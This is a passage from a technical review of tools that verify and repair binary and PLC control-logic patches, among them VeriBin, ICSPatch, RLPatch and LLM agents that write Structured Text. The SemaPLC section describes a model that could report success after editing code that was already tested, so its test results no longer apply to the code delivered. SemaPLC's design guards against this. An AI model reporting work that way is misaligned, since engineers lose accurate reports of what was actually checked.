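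Next, VeriBin pairs valid paths. A patched path matches an original path if every input that takes the patched path also takes the original one. Here, the solver searches for a value of a that satisfies "0 ≤ a ≤ 1023" but not "a ≤ 1023". No such value exists, so the two valid paths form a pair and P1 holds. In a larger function, VeriBin first tries the pairs with the most blocks in common. The two paths here have four and three blocks, and three blocks match, so their similarity score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

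VeriBin then compares what the paired paths do. Both write the result of `bar(b)` to the same array entry, which satisfies P2. They also return 0 (P3) and call `bar` with the argument b (P4). The added check moved later code by six bytes, so the instruction that computes the array's address contains the offset 0x2ec3 in the original and 0x2ebd in the patched version. Each offset is added to the address of the next instruction, so both give the address 0x4040. The symbolic values therefore agree, although a plain comparison of bytes would report a difference.

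Local variables can also move when a compiler rebuilds a function. In a patch to code that reads PNG images, one added check made the function's stack area 16 bytes larger, which changed the address of a buffer that the function passed to other functions. VeriBin looks for such shifts, for example by testing whether all the mismatched variables have moved by the same distance. It lists each assumed shift in its report so an analyst can check it. When VeriBin didn't look for shifts, its test accuracy fell from 93.0% to 81.4%.

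When VeriBin cannot pair every valid path in a function, it joins the conditions of all valid paths in each version with "or" and compares the two versions as a whole, which produces much larger formulas. For functions whose paths could be paired, comparing them pair by pair cut the average time for checking the properties from 194 to 47 seconds. The average time for the whole analysis barely changed, from 1,300 to 1,294 seconds, partly because VeriBin can spend ten minutes searching for pairs before it gives up.

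### Questions for an analyst

Some patches fail a property although most engineers would accept them. A patch may clear a buffer with an extra function call, add a log message or replace a library function with an equivalent one. VeriBin locates the difference that caused the failure and asks an analyst about it. The question may concern:

- a different value written to memory
- an extra or missing write
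- a call to a different function
- an extra or missing call
- a different argument

If the analyst accepts the difference, VeriBin adds this as an assumption and repeats the check. An analyst who is unsure can answer no, and VeriBin classifies the patch as not safe.

One of the test programs, which DARPA supplied, encrypts log messages before sending them over a CAN bus, a type of network common in vehicles. Its patch replaces the insecure cipher 3DES with AES. VeriBin detects that the program now calls a different function and prompts the user to say whether the old and new functions are equivalent. Wu and colleagues consider it reasonable to answer yes, and with that answer all four properties hold. But AES produces different encrypted messages, so the answer is right only if the devices that read the log also switch to AES. VeriBin can't check whether they do, because it examines only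 the patched program.

The comparison can also expose a hidden change. In 2024, researchers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux. A script had inserted the malicious code during the build, so a review of the source changes would probably have missed it. Wu and colleagues compared the last clean version of the compiled library with the first compromised one. In one function, VeriBin found an additional call and a different computation of the return value, which violated P4 and P3. But on its own, VeriBin also classified most of the ordinary security patches in its evaluation as not safe. A reviewer can use such a result to decide where to look, but still has to recognize the malicious code.

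### Results on 125 patches

Wu and colleagues collected 125 pairs of original and patched binaries. Sixty-two came from MicroPatch Bench, another research group's set of real fixes for open-source programs. Seven came from DARPA's program on small binary patches and run on embedded hardware of the kind used in vehicles. The other 56 were FFmpeg fixes that each changed at most three functions, with none larger than 2,000 bytes.

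VeriBin could analyze 86 of the 125. Of the rest, 21 needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory and 13 ran for more than eight hours. In four cases the tools could not find the changed function, and one program was for an unsupported processor.

| | With symbols | Stripped | With symbols and an analyst's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches analyzed | 86 | 85 | 86 |
| Correct "safe" results | 28 | 27 | 46 |
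| Correct "not safe" results | 52 | 49 | 34 |
| Unsafe patches classified as safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other errors | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 89.4% | 93.0% |

The "other errors" are cases where VeriBin classified a safe patch as unsafe or reported the wrong property as failing. If the 34 patches that exceeded the time or memory limit also count as errors, accuracy falls to 66.7%.

Most of VeriBin's correct results are "not safe", which leaves an engineer with more work to do. Without an analyst's answers, VeriBin marked 28 of the 125 patches (22%) as safe. With those answers, it marked 46 (37%) as safe. It never marked an unsafe patch as safe, but the main test included only 54 unsafe patches, so the true error rate could still be about 5%.

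Of the six errors on binaries with symbols, two occurred because the analysis tool angr reconstructed the function's structure incorrectly. Two involved changes inside loops, one involved calls through function pointers, and one involved global variables that other functions set. Stripping the symbols caused four more errors, mostly because the tools incorrectly identified a function's arguments or whether it returned a value. An analyst could have corrected these four by hand.

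VeriBin generated 115 questions about 49 of the patches, an average of 1.3 per patch across all 86. Wu and colleagues estimate that an analyst needs about ten minutes to answer each question. They base this on the experience of two of the researchers, who had already read the source code of every patch to establish the correct results. An engineer who has only a stripped binary may take longer and make more mistakes. Five patches needed manual corrections because VeriBin had missed some of their error paths.

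VeriBin's analysis took about 22 minutes on average, after about 15 minutes of preparation, on a server with 256 processors and a terabyte of memory. One patch to a hashing function took six hours to analyze, most of it spent in the solver.

Wu and colleagues also ran SPIDER on the source code of the same patches. It handled 79 of the 125, classified 49 of those correctly, and wrongly approved about 28% of the unsafe ones. VeriBin correctly judged whether a patch was safe for 83 of the 86 it handled. Part of the difference arises because SPIDER ignores some additional function calls.

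### What a "Safe to Apply" result leaves open

Two small changes to the array example show how much a patch can get wrong and still satisfy all four properties:

| The patch also rejects | P1 to P4 | Index 0, a legitimate value | Negative indexes that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < 0 | all hold | works | none |
| a < −5 | all hold | works | −5 to −1 |
| a < 1 | all hold | rejected | none |

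The condition "a < −5" gives a superficial patch because indexes −5 to −1 still write in front of the array. VeriBin does not detect this because the original function wrote there too. The condition "a < 1" fixes the vulnerability but also rejects index 0, which is valid. The properties allow this because they treat everything the patch rejects as invalid. An ordinary test with index 0 would catch the mistake. Finding the superficial patch would require a different solver query, one that checks whether any accepted index lies outside the array. Wu and colleagues suggest combining VeriBin with fuzzing focused on the patched code.

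The properties also do not limit what a program does along an error path. The PNG patch ends the program by calling `exit` when an image is too large. VeriBin correctly classified the patch as safe under its definition, and exiting may be acceptable for an image viewer, but it could cause an outage in a program that controls machinery. VeriBin does not measure the time or memory a patch adds, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is crucial for embedded systems with strict deadlines. A patch could satisfy all four properties and still make a PLC exceed its maximum scan time.

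If VeriBin misclassifies a valid path as an error path, it leaves that path out of the comparison. About 12% of the 2,676 paths it marked as error paths in the tests were valid. None of these mistakes led it to approve an unsafe patch, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen. In the extreme case, VeriBin would mark every path as an error path and have nothing left to compare.

Loops cause a similar gap. VeriBin visits each block at most twice on any path, so it can miss a difference that appears only on a later pass through a loop. It warns the analyst if it never reached a block that the patch changed, but not if it reached the block and stopped before the pass on which the two versions diverge.

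Many of the analyses that ran out of time or memory did so because the number of paths grew rapidly. Wu and colleagues found that the cause was the complexity of the function rather than the patch, so VeriBin may be unable to check even a one-line fix in a large function.

VeriBin doesn't examine the function's callers, so it may flag a difference that none of them could trigger. It also can't check whether the callers will handle a newly added error code correctly.

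VeriBin takes two binaries as input, and none of its checks depends on whether an engineer or a language model wrote the patch. However, Wu and colleagues do not describe any of their test patches as model-written, and Dai and colleagues did not run VeriBin on the patches that models wrote with SCRIBE. Those patches might be harder for VeriBin to analyze because SCRIBE's recompilation can change a function's machine code throughout. Wu and colleagues built both versions of most of their test programs from nearly identical source code, so most blocks were easy to match.

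### SABRE starts from a recorded attack

VeriBin needs a finished patch. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes SABRE, a tool that starts from an attack on a small embedded device and generates the patch itself. SABRE uses program analysis, needs no source code and supports the TI MSP430 and ARM Cortex-M microcontroller families.

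A protected component on the device logs the program's route through its code and sends the log to the owner's computer. SABRE follows the log through the binary and keeps its own list of the addresses that functions should return to. If the program returned to a different address, an attacker has probably overwritten the correct one. Some devices save memory by sending only a short hash of the whole route, but then the owner can't tell which return went wrong.

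SABRE next works backward from the corrupted address to reconstruct, in symbolic form, the memory state that led to the corruption. It then follows the data forward to find the instruction that caused it. It can generate patches for buffer overflows and for use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. According to Caulfield and colleagues, SABRE also validates that the patch is effective, which VeriBin does not, although a log records only one route to the defect.

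### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Showing that no input can trigger a memory error requires a proof. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs that Anthropic's language model Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries.

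All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had harnesses. Anthropic and Theorem turned the harnesses into formal statements about every input up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for each of 239 harnesses and any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check).

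The proofs cover compiled RISC-V programs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. They rely on a mathematical model of the processor and Linux, and assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof checker whose small core verified every step, so an error by Claude would have made a proof fail. However, Rocq can't check whether the model matches a real device.

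The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, more than 30 per instruction. Even so, EconoTimes reports that the whole project took a few weeks.

OpenNET reports that Claude, while working on the proofs, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof of such a program is much stronger evidence for the fix than a successful replay.

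The property Claude proved is in one respect the reverse of VeriBin's. It rules out crashes but does not require the library to produce correct results, so someone would still need to check those with tests or a comparison with the original. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard.

Each proof applies to one harness and one compiled program. Other functions in the same library may still have bugs, and so may a version compiled for a router's ARM processor. The owner of an abandoned commercial binary with no harness would first have to define what to prove.

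Most laptops and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a 64-bit x86 Linux program from start to finish, including the standard C library compiled into it. Zellic and V12 combine AI models with guidance from human experts, and aim to make the method reusable for other binaries.

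## ICSPatch: repairing compiled control logic while the controller runs

SCRIBE and VeriBin work on ordinary executable files, and an operator has to restart a program to use the patched version. Many PLCs run control logic in a vendor's own format, and the plant can't easily stop them. Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos (2023) present ICSPatch, a tool that locates a memory error in compiled control logic and repairs it in the memory of the running controller. They know of no earlier attempt to automate both steps. ICSPatch fills in prewritten patch templates according to fixed rules and uses no language model, so it is a useful baseline for later agents such as SCARA.

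### Why ordinary tools fail on CODESYS programs

ICSPatch targets CODESYS, which at least 80 device vendors use. *PLC-BinX* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that CODESYS's proprietary program files lack the header and section table that ordinary tools use to find where the code begins.

Functions in a CODESYS program call each other through an address table that the runtime fills in when it loads the program, so a tool that reads only the file can't determine where these calls lead. The compiler also passes all function arguments through memory, whereas SCRIBE's corrections rely on the usual convention of passing the first few in registers.

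The control logic runs inside the runtime's process and shares its memory, so a bad write in the logic can crash the runtime and stop the controller. The compiler adds no stack canaries to detect such writes.

Two earlier hotpatching tools for embedded devices, HERA and RapidPatch, repair the operating system and need an existing patch. HERA also needs debugging hardware that the PLCs in ICSPatch's tests lack. CODESYS lets an engineer hold a variable at a fixed value while the logic runs, but it recompiles the program and downloads it to the controller again after any code change.

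### From a crash to the place to patch

ICSPatch starts from a proof-of-concept input that crashes the control program. Rajput and colleagues found theirs with ICSFuzz, a forerunner of the fuzzer ICSQuartz. The user loads the control program onto a second PLC, kept for development, where a crash does no harm. They then set the crashing input and copy out the memory of the runtime, the control logic and the shared libraries. Copying took about 12 minutes in the one case that Rajput and colleagues timed in detail.

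Using the memory image avoids the difficulty of working with the file format, because the runtime has already loaded the code and filled in the address table. ICSPatch loads the image into angr, the analysis tool that VeriBin also uses, and runs a scan cycle. Although angr can treat inputs as unknowns, ICSPatch gives it the actual crashing values, so it follows only the path that leads to the crash. Every data dependency it records on that path is real, which reduces the risk of patching the wrong place in a plant's controller. However, the analysis doesn't cover other inputs.

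During the run, ICSPatch checks memory accesses against a set of rules. One rule flags writes to the runtime's stack, and another flags changes to the address table, which should stay the same after the first scan cycle. Damage within the control logic's own memory is harder to recognize. To detect it, ICSPatch runs the program on legitimate inputs, records where each function writes within its part of the stack, and then looks for differences when it runs the crashing input. ICSPatch can detect only the kinds of error that someone has written a rule for.

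The instruction that breaks a rule is often the wrong place for a patch, because it may belong to a library function that other parts of the program use safely. ICSPatch therefore traces the bad value back to the control logic with a data dependence graph. The graph's nodes represent instructions, memory locations and changes to registers, and its edges show how values pass between them. Rajput and colleagues give an example in which a length passes through four stages:

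1. The control logic stores the length in memory as an argument for a runtime function.
2. The runtime function loads the length and calls the C library.
3. A loop in the library counts down from the length as it writes.
4. One of the loop's writes lands in the runtime's stack and breaks a rule.

ICSPatch starts at the countdown in stage 3 and follows the edges backward to the memory location in stage 1. That location holds the length just before execution leaves the control logic, so a patch there affects only this call. When a function has two arguments that could cause the error, the user chooses between them.

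### Filling in and installing the patch

For reads and writes outside a buffer, ICSPatch's template corrects the length if it exceeds an upper limit. The user has to supply the limit because ICSPatch can't work out a suitable one. For attacks that overwrite an entry in the address table, the template restores the correct address, which ICSPatch reads from the live controller.

Unlike the early return in the 64-byte example, the length patch lets the copy go ahead with a corrected length, so the control logic may continue with truncated data. Whether this is acceptable depends on the industrial process.

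Before installation, ICSPatch adds the patch to the memory image and replays the proof-of-concept input in angr. It also checks for endless loops, dangerous instructions, writes outside the control logic's stack and violations of its detection rules. Rajput and colleagues call this a safety check and acknowledge that ICSPatch cannot verify that a patch is correct. They leave that decision to process engineers working on the development PLC. For example, if a user entered a limit of 32 for a 64-byte buffer, the patch could pass all these checks and still cut off legitimate messages.

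To install the patch, the user connects to the live PLC over the network with administrator rights and loads a small module into its Linux kernel. The module writes the patch into unused memory and puts its address in an empty slot of the address table. Neither step affects the running program. The module then changes one instruction so that the call goes to the patch first and then to the original function. This write took less than half a microsecond in the tests. The module cancels the installation if the memory doesn't have the expected contents.

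The runtime must not execute during the last write. The test controllers have a single processor core, and their runtime used only 11% to 14% of the processor's time, so the module can write while the runtime is idle. The module also briefly disables interrupts. A controller with several cores would need a more complex method.

ICSPatch changes only the controller's memory, so a restart would reload the original program and its vulnerability. The owner would then have to reapply the patch or install a corrected program.

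### What the 24 synthetic programs tested

Rajput and colleagues wrote 24 vulnerable control programs for five settings: aircraft flight control, an anaerobic digestion reactor, a chemical plant, a desalination plant and a smart grid.

| Vulnerability class | Programs | What the patch does | Added time per scan cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 8 | limits a length | 0.05–17.4 µs |
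| Out-of-bounds read | 6 | limits a length | 0.17–4.42 µs |
| Improper input validation | 5 | limits a length | 0.97–2.63 µs |
| Command injection through the address table | 5 | restores an address | 2.07–4.19 µs |

ICSPatch located the vulnerability in all 24 programs, and in 20 more from the earlier ICSFuzz project. Each patch was 56 or 64 bytes long. ICSPatch generated a patch in less than a quarter of a second and installed it in at most about a third of a second, but the safety check took up to seven minutes.

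The largest delay, 17.4 microseconds, occurred in a program where the attack input also made the control logic initialize a larger array. This legitimate operation caused the delay, not the patch. In the other 23 programs, the delay was at most 4.4 microseconds. This is up to 28% of the time these small programs take to run, but very little compared with typical scan cycles, which last from a few milliseconds to a few seconds.

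For a more realistic trial, Rajput and colleagues connected a real Wago PLC to a simulation of a desalination plant that evaporates seawater in stages. They say the simulation was validated against a real plant in Saudi Arabia. The PLC controlled the flow of steam. In the simulation's hundredth cycle, an attack made the control logic copy too much data. Without the patch, the runtime crashed and the flow of fresh water fell sharply. With the patch, the control logic kept working and its output did not change.

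The trial covered one vulnerability and one attack, and it shows that a patched controller can keep a simulated process running. Results on the 24 programs are weak evidence of how often ICSPatch would succeed in real plants, because Rajput and colleagues wrote the programs around eight memory functions and faulty array indexes, and designed the rules and templates for the same kinds of error. The dataset is less varied than its four classes suggest, since the five "improper input validation" cases are also out-of-bounds writes. The ICSFuzz programs mostly contain out-of-bounds writes too.

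A real control program may have more than one flaw, but ICSPatch repairs only the first it encounters. If the control logic passes the same malicious length to two memory functions, the result is a superficial patch that protects the first call and leaves the second exposed. Rajput and colleagues also did not compare their patched programs with versions a programmer had corrected in the source code, so apart from the desalination trial there is little evidence that the patches preserve the programs' normal behavior.

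### RLPatch adapts the vendor's own fix

A PLC's firmware can also have vulnerabilities. The vendor has often published a fix, but operators have to stop the controller to install it. *Save the Bruised Striver* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes RLPatch, which extracts the fix from the new firmware and applies it to the old firmware while the controller runs. The researchers tested it on three Rockwell PLCs without access to the source code.

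RLPatch extracts details of each vulnerability from the vendor's release notes, such as which control instruction triggers it. Engineers then write a small control program that uses this instruction with recognizable values, and they watch through the controller's debug port to see which part of the firmware reads those values. RLPatch compares that code with the same function in the new firmware and adapts the official fix to the old version's addresses and registers. Match & Mend also transplants fixes between compiled versions, but it patches library files rather than a running controller.

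RLPatch applies the patch by setting a breakpoint at the vulnerable code. When the processor reaches it, an exception handler sends execution to the patch and then back to the instruction after the vulnerable code. RLPatch transfers new patches in small pieces at the end of each scan cycle. The test controllers stop if a cycle exceeds 10 milliseconds, but the test program needed less than half a millisecond, leaving ample time for the transfer.

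Zhou and colleagues check the reliability of a patch in several ways:

- They inspect the patch by hand and reject it if it restructures data or program logic.
- They vary each input field, using minimum, maximum and out-of-range values for whole numbers.
- They run a test program with 140 control instructions on the PLC, and discard patches that crash it or make an instruction fail.
- They compare the patched controller's outputs with those of a controller running the vendor's updated firmware, given the same inputs and starting state.

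ICSPatch can't use the last check because it has no official fix to compare with. That check can reveal a patch that blocks an attack but changes normal behavior, although only for the inputs the engineers try. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many inputs they compared.

The release notes for 13 firmware versions listed 68 serious faults, counting a fault once for each version it affected. Zhou and colleagues reproduced 67 and made a patch for each. The other had already been fixed, contrary to the release notes. They then attacked patched controllers through 20 different vulnerabilities, and none of the attacks succeeded.

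With hardware breakpoints, the patches lengthened the scan cycle by less than 0.7%. One of the controllers has only two hardware breakpoints, so further patches need software breakpoints, which lengthened the cycle by 2.7% to 4.7%. Zhou and colleagues also measured jitter, the deviation of a scan cycle from its ideal length. Average jitter did not change during patching, but on the worst-affected controller the largest deviation reached 529 microseconds, compared with 450 in normal operation.

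Zhou and colleagues also tried RLPatch on a test pipeline that used compressed air to simulate gas. Before patching, three attacks on one controller reduced gas delivery by about a third over 15 minutes. They then patched the controller while it was running and repeated the attacks, which no longer affected delivery. As in the desalination trial, they replayed known attacks on real control hardware.

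Before using RLPatch, Zhou and colleagues needed four months to understand the first controller, though only a day for each of the others. They also had to build its update handler into the firmware, so an owner would normally have to schedule at least one stop before the first live patch. Reverse engineering the firmware breaks the manufacturer's terms of service and voids the warranty, and an exposed debug port gives attackers another way in. RLPatch can repair a vulnerability only if the vendor has published a fix.

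### Can a language model edit what researchers recover from a PLC binary?

To repair control logic the way SCRIBE's users repair ordinary binaries, a language model would need readable code that compiles for the target PLC.

Researchers have recovered such code for some controllers. Senthivel, Dhungana and colleagues (2018) built a decompiler for ladder logic, a graphical PLC language that looks like circuit diagrams, and it perfectly reconstructed their test programs. But *From Control Application to Control Logic* (2024) still calls extracting control logic from a running PLC an unresolved problem. For Siemens controllers, Rajput and colleagues suggest using a commercial decompiler from PNF Software. The company warns that the decompiler has limited support for timers and counters, which are common in control programs.

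PLC-BinX, which Jia and colleagues published in May 2026, analyzes binaries from four PLC toolchains, including CODESYS. It recovers function boundaries, instructions, the calls between functions and any names left in the file. Much of its work is separating the control logic from the runtime code, because a typical binary has two or three control-logic functions among several hundred to over a thousand others.

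Jia and colleagues checked PLC-BinX's results for 100 CODESYS programs against the source code. It had recovered 272 of the 317 control-logic functions (86%), and in 71 of the programs it had recovered every one. The functions it missed were mostly small helpers, some of which the compiler may have merged into other functions.

The researchers also tested whether a classifier could use the information PLC-BinX recovers. It identified the toolchain of all 2,431 binaries, but sorted only 49% correctly into 22 categories by purpose, such as signal processing or string functions. An earlier method that uses raw bytes sorted 12% correctly. For these tests, PLC-BinX replaces registers and numbers with generic labels, which helps a classifier compare programs but removes the array sizes and limits that a security patch depends on. PLC-BinX also does not produce source code that can be edited and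 recompiled.

*PLC-Bin2Src* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second tool, which looks for existing source code that matches a PLC binary. The tool converts the binary and a collection of Structured Text files into C-like code, then ranks the files by how closely their operations, function calls and any surviving names match those of the binary. In tests on 2,358 binaries, it ranked the correct file first in 95.9% of cases and among the top five in 99.7%. Each search covered between 482 and 640 files and always included the correct one.

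If PLC-Bin2Src finds the right source file, a language model could edit it and the vendor's compiler could build a new version. Jia and colleagues did not try this; they propose the tool for identifying reused components and checking them for vulnerabilities. The tool uses the C-like code only for comparison. It is most likely to help with widely shared libraries, since the source of logic written for a single plant is unlikely to be in any collection.

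Some of the tool's mistakes would matter for a repair. It once ranked a file called `STACK_16` above the correct `STACK_32`, with almost identical scores. The names suggest two sizes of the same component, and a bounds check copied from the wrong one could have the wrong limit. The test binaries kept many of their original names. When Jia and colleagues left out the separate comparison of names, the share of correct first choices fell only to 93.6%, but they did not test binaries with deliberately removed or disguised names.

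Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, come closer to producing editable code, but they don't use the binary. They give the language model Claude a summary of a controller's recorded inputs and outputs and ask it to write a Structured Text program that behaves the same way. An interpreter runs the program on the recorded inputs, and Claude can revise it after seeing where its outputs differ from the recorded ones.

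Of 47 programs, 43 reproduced the recording exactly. On new random inputs, the recovered programs agreed with the originals in 94% of scan cycles on average. An independent compiler accepted 74 of the 86 best programs from all the experiments, and the other 12 had only minor syntax errors.

Most of the remaining mistakes were in branches that the recording never exercised. For 31 programs, Chang and Khan added a second recording designed to reach rare behavior, and average agreement on further inputs of this kind rose from 80% to 98%. The owner of a running plant may be unable to feed such inputs to the controller. A recording of normal operation is also unlikely to include the oversized length or invalid index that triggers a vulnerability, so Claude would have no evidence of how the original program handles it. Chang and Khan did not test security repairs, and their 47 programs had no arrays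 among their inputs or outputs.

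## From LLM4PLC to SemaPLC: models that rewrite control programs until a checker accepts them

When a plant still has the Structured Text source of its control program, a language model can edit that source directly, so nobody needs to patch the compiled version. Since 2024, researchers have connected models to compilers and other checkers, and the model tries again when a checker rejects its program. How useful this is depends on what the checker can detect.

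### The loop in LLM4PLC

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, describe an early version. An engineer explains in ordinary language what a machine should do. The model plans the program as a set of states, with conditions for moving from one to the next, and then writes the Structured Text. Two tools check the result:

1. MATIEC, an open-source compiler, looks for errors such as bad syntax. LLM4PLC returns one error at a time to the model, because a single mistake often causes several error messages.
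2. nuXmv, a model checker, tests whether the program satisfies formal statements of the requirements. If it doesn't, a model checker can produce a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs and states that leads to the violation.

The model revises the program after each failure, and the engineer can step in at any point.

Fakih and colleagues tried this on a model factory with an automated warehouse, where an arm fetches components from shelves. According to the plan, the arm should leave its waiting state only if someone presses the red button and the arm is empty. The published excerpts show three changes:

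| First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|
| `componentHomeSlot: TUPLE OF (INT, INT);` | `componentHomeSlot: ARRAY[1..2] OF INT;` |
| `IF xPos < 1950 THEN` | `IF xPos < 1900 THEN` |
| `IF "RED BTN" THEN` | `IF "RED BTN" AND NOT componentInHand THEN` |

Structured Text has no tuple type, so a compiler rejects the first line. The other two faulty lines are valid code. The last one ignores whether the arm already holds a component. A model checker can find this mistake if one of the formal statements requires the arm to be empty. The counterexample would be a scan cycle in which the button is pressed and `componentInHand` is true. The paper prints the code before and after both checks but not the messages in between, so readers cannot tell which check led to which change.

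The model also translates the requirements into the formal statements. If it gets a requirement wrong in the same way in both the statements and the code, nuXmv will accept the wrong program, so an engineer needs to review both.

The paper's best-known result is a rise in the "generation success rate", the share of 40 test programs that compiled, from 47% to 72%. The paper gives no comparable figure for the model checker. PLC experts also rated the code, and the average correctness score for GPT-4's code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

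### Security work on Structured Text stops at detection

LLM4PLC and its successors mostly repair code the model has just written. Fakih and colleagues did train models to fix existing programs, but they made the faulty examples by deleting random lines from library code until it no longer compiled. A model can learn to repair syntax from such examples, but not to find a missing bounds check.

*Large Language Models for Programming Industrial Control Systems* (Dharmaji, 2024), a master's thesis by one of LLM4PLC's developers, presents LLM4PLC and LLM4CVE as two separate projects. LLM4CVE repairs functions with published vulnerabilities. Its main result is that, with a Llama 3 model, the patches became 20% more similar to the reference fixes, which is a weak measure of security.

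Published research on security flaws in Structured Text itself appears to stop at detection. *Fine-Tune LLMs for PLC Code Security* (2025) trains three small open models to recognize five kinds of flaw:

- logic bombs, which are hidden instructions that cause harm once a trigger occurs
- race conditions
- duplicate writes to the same output
- missing input validation
- insecure state machines

In one example, a logic bomb waits until an hour after a counter reaches 1,000, then doubles a motor's speed and reverses its direction. The researchers had Claude and DeepSeek insert the flaws into open-source programs from Siemens' SIMATIC AX platform. They tested the detectors on 500 flawed and 100 safe samples. After training, StarCoder2 flagged over 75% of the flawed samples, and CodeLlama flagged 45% (226). The detectors could do worse on engineers' own mistakes, because language models wrote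 the flaws in both the training and test data.

The paper suggests that a tool like LLM4CVE might one day rewrite insecure Structured Text, but its own system only reports the flaw. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) is also about detection, using formal verification. Most of the evidence on whether a model can safely change a control program therefore comes from systems that write new programs.

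### Automating the loop: Agents4PLC and AutoPLC

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, divided the work among several language-model agents. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes the system as fully automated, with separate agents for syntax and verification. With GPT-4o, the system had a verification rate of 68% on 16 easy tasks and 42.3% on seven medium ones.

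Vendors' versions of Structured Text differ, so a program that an open-source compiler accepts may fail in the plant's own software. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes its error messages from two commercial programming environments, Siemens' TIA Portal and CODESYS. It also gives the model similar programs and descriptions of the vendor's functions. The model corrects declaration errors first, since one undeclared variable can cause many later errors. It replaces only the faulty lines, in at most three rounds.

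On a set of 914 tasks, more than 90% of AutoPLC's programs compiled. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model AutoPLC uses, wrote programs without AutoPLC, between 15% and 58% compiled, depending on the source of the tasks. Without the repair rounds, AutoPLC's compilation rate on the two sets of Siemens tasks fell from 93% to 66% and from 91% to 64%.

Yang and colleagues also tested 71 CODESYS programs that had compiled, and only 35 passed every test. Experts who reviewed a sample of compiled programs mostly rated them as safe, but found that several had inadequate input checks, a flaw that does not stop a program from compiling. One engineer noted that a program should return an error or a default value if it receives a zero or negative frequency.

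An unreliable checker can make a model's code worse. When Yang and colleagues reran LLM4PLC without an engineer, only 36% of its programs for the Agents4PLC tasks compiled, compared with 83% for GPT-4o, the model it used, working alone. They found that MATIEC sometimes misled the model by reporting errors in correct code. GPT-4o also struggled to write valid formal statements for nuXmv. The rerun shows how much the original system depended on human intervention.

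### SemaPLC separates the decision from the model

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, built *SemaPLC* to write new sections for existing plant projects. If a model tests a program, edits it again and then reports success, the test results no longer apply to the code that the engineer receives. SemaPLC addresses this problem with a rule that the model cannot override.

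SemaPLC first retrieves the variables and interfaces that the project already uses. The model then writes the new section, which has to pass three checks:

- The model reviews the code against the requirements, using the developers' checklist. One item asks whether the program ever sets each declared output.
- A compiler builds the new section together with the rest of the project.
- SemaPLC loads a test copy into a PLC runtime, sets its inputs and compares its outputs with the expected values.

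In SemaPLC, software outside the model decides whether the program is finished. It counts a check as passed only if the tool's log shows the pass. Any edit cancels all earlier results, because even a small change to a starting value can affect several checks. SemaPLC allows at most two repairs per check and reports the task as incomplete if the check still fails.

SemaPLC shares a weakness with LLM4PLC. The model derives the expected outputs from the written requirements, so the code and its tests can contain the same misinterpretation, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge.

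### A wrong setpoint in a refinery program

One test task comes from a coking refinery. If a flow is too low, the program must set a controller to 500. If the transmitter that measures the flow fails, the program must set the controller to 2500, even if the flow is also too low.

The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC did not compile. Those from Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did, but each contained a different mistake:

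| Program | Low flow only | Fault only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required value | 500 | 2500 | 2500 |
| Agents4PLC | 500 | 2500 | 500 |
| SemaPLC, first attempt | 2500 | 2500 | 2500 |

Tu and colleagues inferred from the source code that the Agents4PLC program first sets the value for a fault, but that a later line overwrites it if the flow is also low. SemaPLC's first attempt used one fixed value for both conditions.

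When SemaPLC's runtime test simulated a low flow, the result was 2500 instead of the expected 500. The mismatch led the model to check the value that the program was passing to the control block. The model changed the program to select a value according to the cause and left the block's interface unchanged. SemaPLC then recompiled the program and repeated the tests, which confirmed the correct values for low flow and for a fault.

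This repair depended on testing both conditions together, because the mistake in the Agents4PLC program occurs only when both hold. A test of low flow alone would not have revealed it.

### How often the programs work

Tu and colleagues compared the systems with seven language models on 117 standalone programming tasks and 65 tasks in which the new code had to work inside an existing project. A model checker judged the finished programs for the standalone tasks. For the project tasks, the researchers scored the programs from 0 to 100 by comparing their outputs with those of a hidden reference program.

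| System | Separate tasks passed | Project tasks compiled | Output score on project tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC, average | 30.2% | 58.7% | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC, average | 62.4% | 81.5% | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC, average | 63.9% | 71.2% | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC, average | 72.6% | 89.4% | 52.2 |
| Agents4PLC with GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 98.5% | 63.6 |
| SemaPLC with GPT-5.5 | 82.1% | 100% | 65.4 |

SemaPLC clearly leads on average, but most of its lead comes from results with weaker models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, it beats Agents4PLC by less than two points on the output score. Tu and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

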